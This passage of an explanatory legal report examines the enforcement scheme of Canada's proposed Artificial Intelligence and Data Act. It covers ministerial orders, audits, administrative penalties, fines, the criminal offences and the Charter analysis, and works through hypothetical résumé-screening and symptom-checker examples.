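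Those responsible for general-purpose systems, which the amendments defined as systems designed for many fields and purposes, would have had separate duties before release, including getting a qualified third party to assess compliance. The amended Act would not have required that assessment for a résumé screener. Developers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video would also have had to make "best efforts" to ensure that the public could identify the output as AI-generated. ISED chose that standard because techniques such as watermarking were still being developed.

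### Harm to groups and to society

AIDA counted only harm to individuals, and critics thought this left out some of the most serious risks of AI. *Submission on the Proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act*, from the Dais, a think tank at Toronto Metropolitan University, recommended adding harm to population groups and communities. The think tank's managing director, Sam Andrey, gave election interference, environmental damage and collective harms to children as examples, according to Law360.

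The government's companion document said that harm could affect many people at once, which made it more severe, and that vulnerable groups such as children might need specific protection. It also said the rules on biased output would make businesses look for discrimination before anyone complained. It described AIDA as the first legal framework in Canada to address systemic bias in commercial AI.

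If the résumé screener lowered the scores of women across thousands of applications, the vendor and the retailer would have had to address the bias under s. 8 without waiting for any one woman to prove a loss. The document overstated the duty when it said that businesses conducting regulated activities had to assess and mitigate bias, because s. 8 applied only to those responsible for high-impact systems.

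The Act would have required much less in Andrey's other examples. A campaign of AI-generated falsehoods could change how people vote without injuring any identifiable voter or discriminating on a prohibited ground. The system's operator would then have had no risk of "harm or biased output" to mitigate, even if the regulations classified the system as high-impact.

The amendments only partly closed this gap. A supplier of a high-impact system would have had to assess its "adverse impacts", a phrase not limited to individuals. But the duty to mitigate still referred to harm and biased output, and the definition of harm did not change. A supplier could therefore have had to identify a danger to an election but would have had no duty under the Act to reduce it.

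### What an applicant could have done

BLG observed that AIDA created no new individual rights. A woman rejected by the résumé screener would have had no right under the Act to be told that a machine had scored her, to demand an explanation or to file a complaint. The companion document noted that human rights commissions already offered redress for discrimination, but that people subject to AI bias "may never be aware that it has occurred". It gave this as a reason for making businesses look for bias themselves. The same reasoning supports telling applicants that a machine scored them.

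According to the Library of Parliament summary, s. 63 of the privacy Act in Bill C-27 would have let people ask an organization to explain an automated prediction, recommendation or decision that could have a significant impact on them. The organization would have had to give the type and source of the personal information used and the main reasons for the result, normally within 30 days. People could have complained to the Privacy Commissioner, and Charland and colleagues describe a right to sue for damages once the Commissioner or the tribunal had found a contravention, or a court had fined the organization for one. The privacy Act gave no explicit right to ask a human employee to reverse the decision.

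These rights would have helped a customer refused by a lender's AI system. They would have done little for the furniture retailer's job applicants, because the privacy Act covered applicants only at federally regulated businesses such as banks and airlines. An applicant rejected by the retailer would have had to rely on provincial law.

The November 2023 amendments would have required operators to tell people when they were communicating with an AI system that they could mistake for a human. That rule would have covered a chatbot that interviewed applicants, but not software that scored their résumés. The retailer would also have had to let "users" comment on the system's performance. The amendments did not define "users", which more naturally describes recruiters who work with the system than applicants it rejects.

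## Ministerial orders, administrative penalties and fines

AIDA gave the minister six powers to issue orders. It also provided for administrative penalties and fines, and individuals convicted of one of the general offences in Part 2 of AIDA could be sentenced to prison.

Suppose a Vancouver company offers a symptom-checking app to people across Canada, and the regulations make the app high-impact. Users complain that it puts women's chest pain down to anxiety and tells them to rest. The minister would have had these powers:

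| Section | Condition for the order | What the minister could order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 13 | None stated | Hand over the general records of measures and of the s. 7 assessment |
| 14 | Reasonable grounds to believe that a high-impact system could result in harm or biased output | Hand over the additional records that regulations required for that system |
| 15 | Reasonable grounds to believe that someone had breached ss. 6 to 12 or a records order | Carry out an audit, or hire an independent auditor, at that person's own expense |
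| 16 | A completed audit | Take any specified measure to address anything in the audit report |
| 17 | Reasonable grounds to believe that a high-impact system posed a serious risk of imminent harm | Stop using the system or making it available |
| 18 | None stated | Publish information related to ss. 6 to 12, an audit or the measures ordered after it |

### From records to a shutdown

Under s. 13, the minister could have asked any business carrying out a regulated activity for its general records without suspecting a breach. Scassa wrote that ministerial oversight was not proactive because the minister needed reasonable grounds to suspect a breach before acting, but that condition applied to audits, not to s. 13. The records only had to describe measures "in general terms", so checking them might have revealed little beyond missing paperwork.

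If the complaints suggested that the app company had no measures against biased output, the minister could have required it to audit itself or hire an independent auditor. Either way, the auditor would have needed qualifications prescribed by the cabinet. The 2022 text gave the minister's own staff no power to enter the company's offices or test the app. The November 2023 amendments would have given the AI and Data Commissioner both powers, and would have allowed audits where a breach was merely likely.

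After an audit, the minister could have ordered measures even if the audit report found no breach. For example, if the auditor remarked that an app ought to work in more languages, a literal reading of s. 16 would have let the minister order the company to add them. The merged text by Austin and colleagues shows that the amendments would have limited these orders to securing compliance or remedying a contravention. If neither was possible, the minister could have ordered the company to withdraw the system.

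Section 17 gave the minister an emergency power that required neither an audit nor a breach. An app that tells someone having a heart attack to rest fits the section's wording well. A tenant-screening system that gradually shuts some families out of housing fits less well, because the harm may not be imminent and biased output alone was not enough. The power also applied only to high-impact systems. If the regulations had left symptom checkers out of that category, the minister could not have used s. 17 against the app, however dangerous it was.

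A section 17 order could have taken effect quickly, because AIDA exempted it from the legal review and registration normally required for federal regulations. The Act provided no appeal against any of the six orders, but a company subject to an order could have asked the Federal Court for judicial review, in which judges usually assess whether a decision was reasonable rather than remaking it.

Section 27 also allowed the minister to publicize a contravention to encourage compliance, if that was in the public interest. Section 28 allowed the minister to publish information about a system that posed a serious risk of imminent harm, without notifying the company or getting its consent, if publication was "essential to prevent the harm". Neither section let the minister publish confidential business information, meaning secret information whose disclosure would cause the company a material loss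 or give its competitors a material gain. So the minister could have warned people about the symptom checker, but not released an internal error analysis that met that definition, even to prevent an injury.

### Ignoring an order

Section 19 required people to obey the minister's orders, but AIDA did not make disobedience an offence in itself. Section 30 created two sets of offences: breaching ss. 6 to 12, and obstructing the minister or an auditor or giving them false or misleading information. A company that destroyed records the minister had asked for would have committed obstruction. It is less clear whether a company that openly kept its system running despite a s. 17 order would have committed an offence. A prosecutor could have argued that open defiance obstructs the minister. The company could have answered that Parliament would have listed s. 19 in s. 30 if it had meant to punish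 disobedience.

That argument is harder to make about the privacy Act in the same bill. According to the Department of Justice, that Act made it an offence to contravene an order that the Privacy Commissioner issued after an inquiry. The November 2023 amendments do not add a similar offence to AIDA, according to the merged text by Austin and colleagues.

AIDA relied on the Federal Court to enforce ministerial orders. Under s. 20, the minister could file a certified copy of an order there, and it immediately became enforceable as an order of the court. If the company still refused to comply, the court could hold it in contempt, which can lead to a fine or, for individuals, imprisonment. This made the orders enforceable in practice, but contempt must be proved beyond a reasonable doubt, which takes time, and a dangerous app might harm its users in the meantime.

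The cabinet could have added a quicker sanction by making a breach of s. 19 subject to an administrative penalty. Prosecutors might also have tried using s. 126 of the Criminal Code, which makes it a general offence to intentionally disobey a federal statute when no law expressly provides a punishment. It is uncertain whether s. 126 would have applied, given the other means of enforcement in AIDA.

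### Who would have enforced the Act

Section 33 allowed, but did not require, the minister to designate a senior official of the department as AI and Data Commissioner and to delegate to that official any power under Part 1 of AIDA except the power to make regulations. In a 2022 bulletin, the law firm Blakes described the Commissioner as the Act's enforcer, which would have been true only if the minister had delegated those powers. Blakes did note that the Privacy Commissioner, by contrast, is independent of the government and answers to Parliament.

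By default, the powers belonged to the Minister of Industry, whose department also promotes Canada's AI industry. The minister might have been urging a company to invest in Canada while deciding whether to order its product off the market. Scassa objected that the Commissioner would have had no independence or security of tenure, and that the same minister would have made policy and enforced it. AIDA also allowed an advisory committee, but she noted that the Act set no rules for its membership and let the minister decide whether to publish the committee's advice.

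Liauw and Krishnamurthy shared this concern and wanted an independent regulator to administer and enforce the Act. Yuka Sai likewise testified to the industry committee that AIDA "denies independent oversight", according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. *Missed opportunities in AI regulation*, a study written after the bill lapsed, treats AIDA as a case study in the conflict between economic development and public concerns.

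According to the companion document archived in AGORA, the government chose ministerial enforcement so that policy and enforcement would develop together as the technology evolved. The Commissioner would have begun with education and assistance, then taken on compliance and enforcement once the Act was in force and businesses had adjusted.

Having one minister write and enforce the rules has some advantages. Officials who handle incidents learn which rules fail, and a minister has to answer for mistakes in the House of Commons. Canada's health minister can already order recalls of dangerous consumer products, but Health Canada, unlike the industry department, is not also responsible for helping the manufacturers it regulates grow. Coordination was also possible without giving one person all the powers, because an independent regulator could have reported what it learned to the department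 that wrote the rules.

In November 2023, the government accepted part of the criticism. ISED acknowledged concerns that enforcement could conflict with its economic priorities, and proposed moving the powers over records and audits from the minister to the Commissioner. The minister could have requested an audit, but the Commissioner would have had to refuse, with written reasons, if there were no reasonable grounds for one. The Commissioner would also have had to publish an annual report on enforcement.

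Under the reform, the Commissioner would still have been an official within ISED, and the minister would have kept the power to order remedial measures, shutdowns and publication. The minister would also have exercised the Commissioner's powers whenever the post was vacant. The minister could therefore have left the symptom checker on the market even after a Commissioner had established that it was dangerous.

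### Administrative monetary penalties

Section 29 provided for administrative monetary penalties (AMPs), which an official or tribunal can impose without a prosecution. Their stated purpose was "to promote compliance with this Part and not to punish". The bill did not specify the amount of these penalties or set a minimum or maximum.

The cabinet would have had to design almost all of the administrative penalty scheme. It could have chosen which provisions carried a penalty, classed violations as minor, serious or very serious, and made each day of a continuing breach a separate violation. It would also have decided which defences were available, which factors determined the amount of a penalty, and who imposed penalties and heard appeals. Scassa objected that nobody could tell from the bill who would make these decisions or what safeguards a business would have.

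The privacy half of Bill C-27 was much more specific about administrative penalties. Charland and colleagues explain that its tribunal could impose penalties of up to the greater of $10 million and 3% of an organization's gross global revenue. AIDA used the same two figures as the ceiling for a criminal fine under s. 30, not for its administrative monetary penalties.

The government could have used either an administrative monetary penalty (AMP) or a prosecution for the same act, but not both. For a late or incomplete public description, an AMP would probably have been more practical. Until the cabinet made regulations for AMPs, the only financial sanctions in AIDA would have been fines after a criminal conviction.

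### Fines for breaching the duties

Under s. 30, any breach of ss. 6 to 12 would have been an offence, from failing to keep a record to releasing a high-impact system with no measures against its risks. Federal prosecutors, who work independently of the industry minister, would have chosen between summary conviction, which is simpler and would have carried lower maximum fines, and indictment, which is for more serious cases. Individuals would have faced a fine of up to $50,000 on summary conviction or one set at the court's discretion on indictment, but no prison term under this section.

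The prosecution would not have had to prove that a company meant to break the rules, but the company could have escaped conviction by establishing that it had exercised due diligence to prevent the offence. The symptom-checker company would have had a good argument if it had tested its app on men and women, acted on the results and kept monitoring complaints, but a weak one if it had bought the model and never tested it.

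Proof that an employee or agent committed the offence was also enough to convict the company, even if the prosecution could not identify that person. To avoid conviction, the company had to prove either that the offence happened without its knowledge or consent or that it had exercised due diligence.

The missing regulations could have made a defence harder, because a company can more easily show that it took reasonable care when the rules specify which tests it must run.

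### The general offences

The highest fines were for the offences in AIDA Part 2. These offences applied to any AI system, high-impact or not, and were not limited to cross-border trade.

Section 38 concerned unlawfully obtained personal information. The prosecution had to prove three things:

- the accused possessed or used personal information;
- the purpose was to design, develop, use or make available an AI system;
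- the accused knew or believed that the information came, directly or indirectly, from an offence in Canada, or from conduct elsewhere that would have been an offence in Canada.

A developer who trained a model on patient records he knew hackers had stolen would have met all three conditions, even if the model never hurt anyone. Possession had its Criminal Code meaning, which includes knowingly keeping something in another person's custody, so records stored on a rented server would probably still have counted as in his possession.

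Section 38 applied only to information obtained through an offence, and the privacy Act made only certain breaches offences. Collecting information without consent was not one of them, although it could lead to an administrative penalty. A company that scraped profile photos without permission would therefore not have violated s. 38 on that ground alone. Blakes read the section too broadly when it gave a breach of the privacy Act's consent rules as an example of an unlawful source.

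Section 39 contained two offences. The first applied to anyone who, without lawful excuse, made an AI system available knowing that its use was likely to cause a person serious physical or psychological harm or substantial property damage, or being reckless about whether it was. The offence also required that the system's use actually cause such harm or damage. Recklessness in Canadian criminal law generally means seeing a risk and taking it anyway. If the Vancouver company's managers had read reports that the app was likely to miss heart attacks but still released it in another province, and a user had suffered serious injury because of its advice, the managers could have faced this charge.

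The second offence in s. 39 covered anyone who made an AI system available to defraud the public and cause an individual substantial economic loss, if the system's use caused that loss. An investment scheme built around a fake trading bot is an obvious example.

Section 39 punished only people who made a system available, although the companion document described these provisions as a ban on "reckless and malicious uses of AI" and Blakes also listed use as an offence under the harm provision. A fraudster who used someone else's voice-cloning tool to empty a victim's bank account would have had to be prosecuted under ordinary fraud law.

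For individuals, s. 40 allowed up to five years less a day in prison on indictment, with or without a fine at the court's discretion. This prison term is just under the five-year maximum at which the Charter guarantees a jury trial. On summary conviction, the maximum was two years less a day in prison, a fine of $100,000, or both.

### What the fines meant for two firms

For organizations, each maximum fine was the greater of a fixed sum and a percentage of gross global revenue. For a conviction on indictment under s. 30, these were $10 million and 3%, so the percentage set the maximum when revenue exceeded about $333 million.

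| Offence | Procedure | Maximum fine | Revenue at which the percentage takes over | Firm with $100 million | Firm with $2 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Breach of ss. 6 to 12, or obstruction (s. 30) | Summary conviction | Greater of $5 million and 2% | $250 million | $5 million | $40 million |
| Same | Indictment | Greater of $10 million and 3% | About $333 million | $10 million | $60 million |
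| General offences (ss. 38 to 40) | Summary conviction | Greater of $20 million and 4% | $500 million | $20 million | $80 million |
| Same | Indictment | Greater of $25 million and 5% | $500 million | $25 million | $100 million |

Blakes gave $25 million or 5% of revenue as the maximum fine for every AIDA offence. This overstated the maximum by $40 million for a firm with $2 billion in revenue that had breached only its high-impact duties. Such a firm would have risked the higher fine only if prosecutors could also prove an offence under s. 38 or s. 39.

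Because of the fixed sums, the maximum fines were largest relative to revenue for small firms. On indictment under s. 30, the maximum was 3% of annual revenue for a firm with $2 billion in revenue, 10% for one with $100 million and 250% for a startup with $4 million. A court could have imposed far less, but the startup's lawyers would still have had to warn it about the maximum. The EU's AI Act instead caps fines for small and medium-sized firms at the lower of the fixed sum and the percentage.

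The revenue used to calculate the maximum fine was from the financial year before sentencing, so a firm that grew quickly while its case went through the courts would have faced a higher maximum. The bill referred to "the person's" revenue and did not mention affiliates. If a court had convicted only the Canadian subsidiary of a foreign technology company, the subsidiary could have argued that its parent's worldwide sales did not count.

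### The Charter and the objections

The Department of Justice examined these powers in its Charter Statement of November 2022. Section 11 of the Charter gives people charged with an offence certain rights, including a fair hearing before an independent tribunal. The department considered AIDA's administrative penalties consistent with that section because they involved no criminal charge and aimed at compliance. But the statement explains that a penalty can count as punishment if it is out of proportion to what regulation requires, so the cabinet would have risked breaching section 11 if it had set the penalties too high.

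On the minister's powers to demand and publish information, the department reasoned that businesses have a reduced expectation of privacy in records a regulator needs to check compliance. It added that courts had upheld similar powers elsewhere.

The prison terms also raised the right to liberty under s. 7 of the Charter. A law that can put someone in prison must not be arbitrary, broader than its purpose requires or grossly disproportionate. The department found no inconsistency, arguing that the general offences targeted blameworthy conduct capable of causing serious harm. This argument is convincing for s. 39, which required both a guilty state of mind and actual harm, but less so for s. 38, which required no harm and, unlike the first offence in s. 39, had no exception for a lawful excuse. A bank that trained a fraud detector on leaked card records to protect the cardholders could have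 fallen within the wording of s. 38.

The Logic reported that digital rights advocates, by contrast, considered the enforcement system "watered-down" and its enforcer insufficiently independent. The maximum fines were large, but s. 39 would have been hard to use. Scassa, discussing lawsuits over AI, noted that complex algorithms and trade secrets often make it difficult to prove what caused a harm. Proving this would have been harder in a criminal trial, where prosecutors would have had to show beyond a reasonable doubt that the symptom checker's advice caused the injury, rather than the patient's illness or a delayed ambulance.

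Scassa also pointed out that AIDA banned no AI technology outright, whereas the EU's proposed law prohibited some practices. If the app company had knowingly released a dangerous product but a doctor had caught every mistake in time, nobody could have prosecuted the company under s. 39. It might still have faced a shutdown order, or a fine under s. 30 for failing to mitigate the risk, but only if the cabinet had classed symptom checkers as high-impact.
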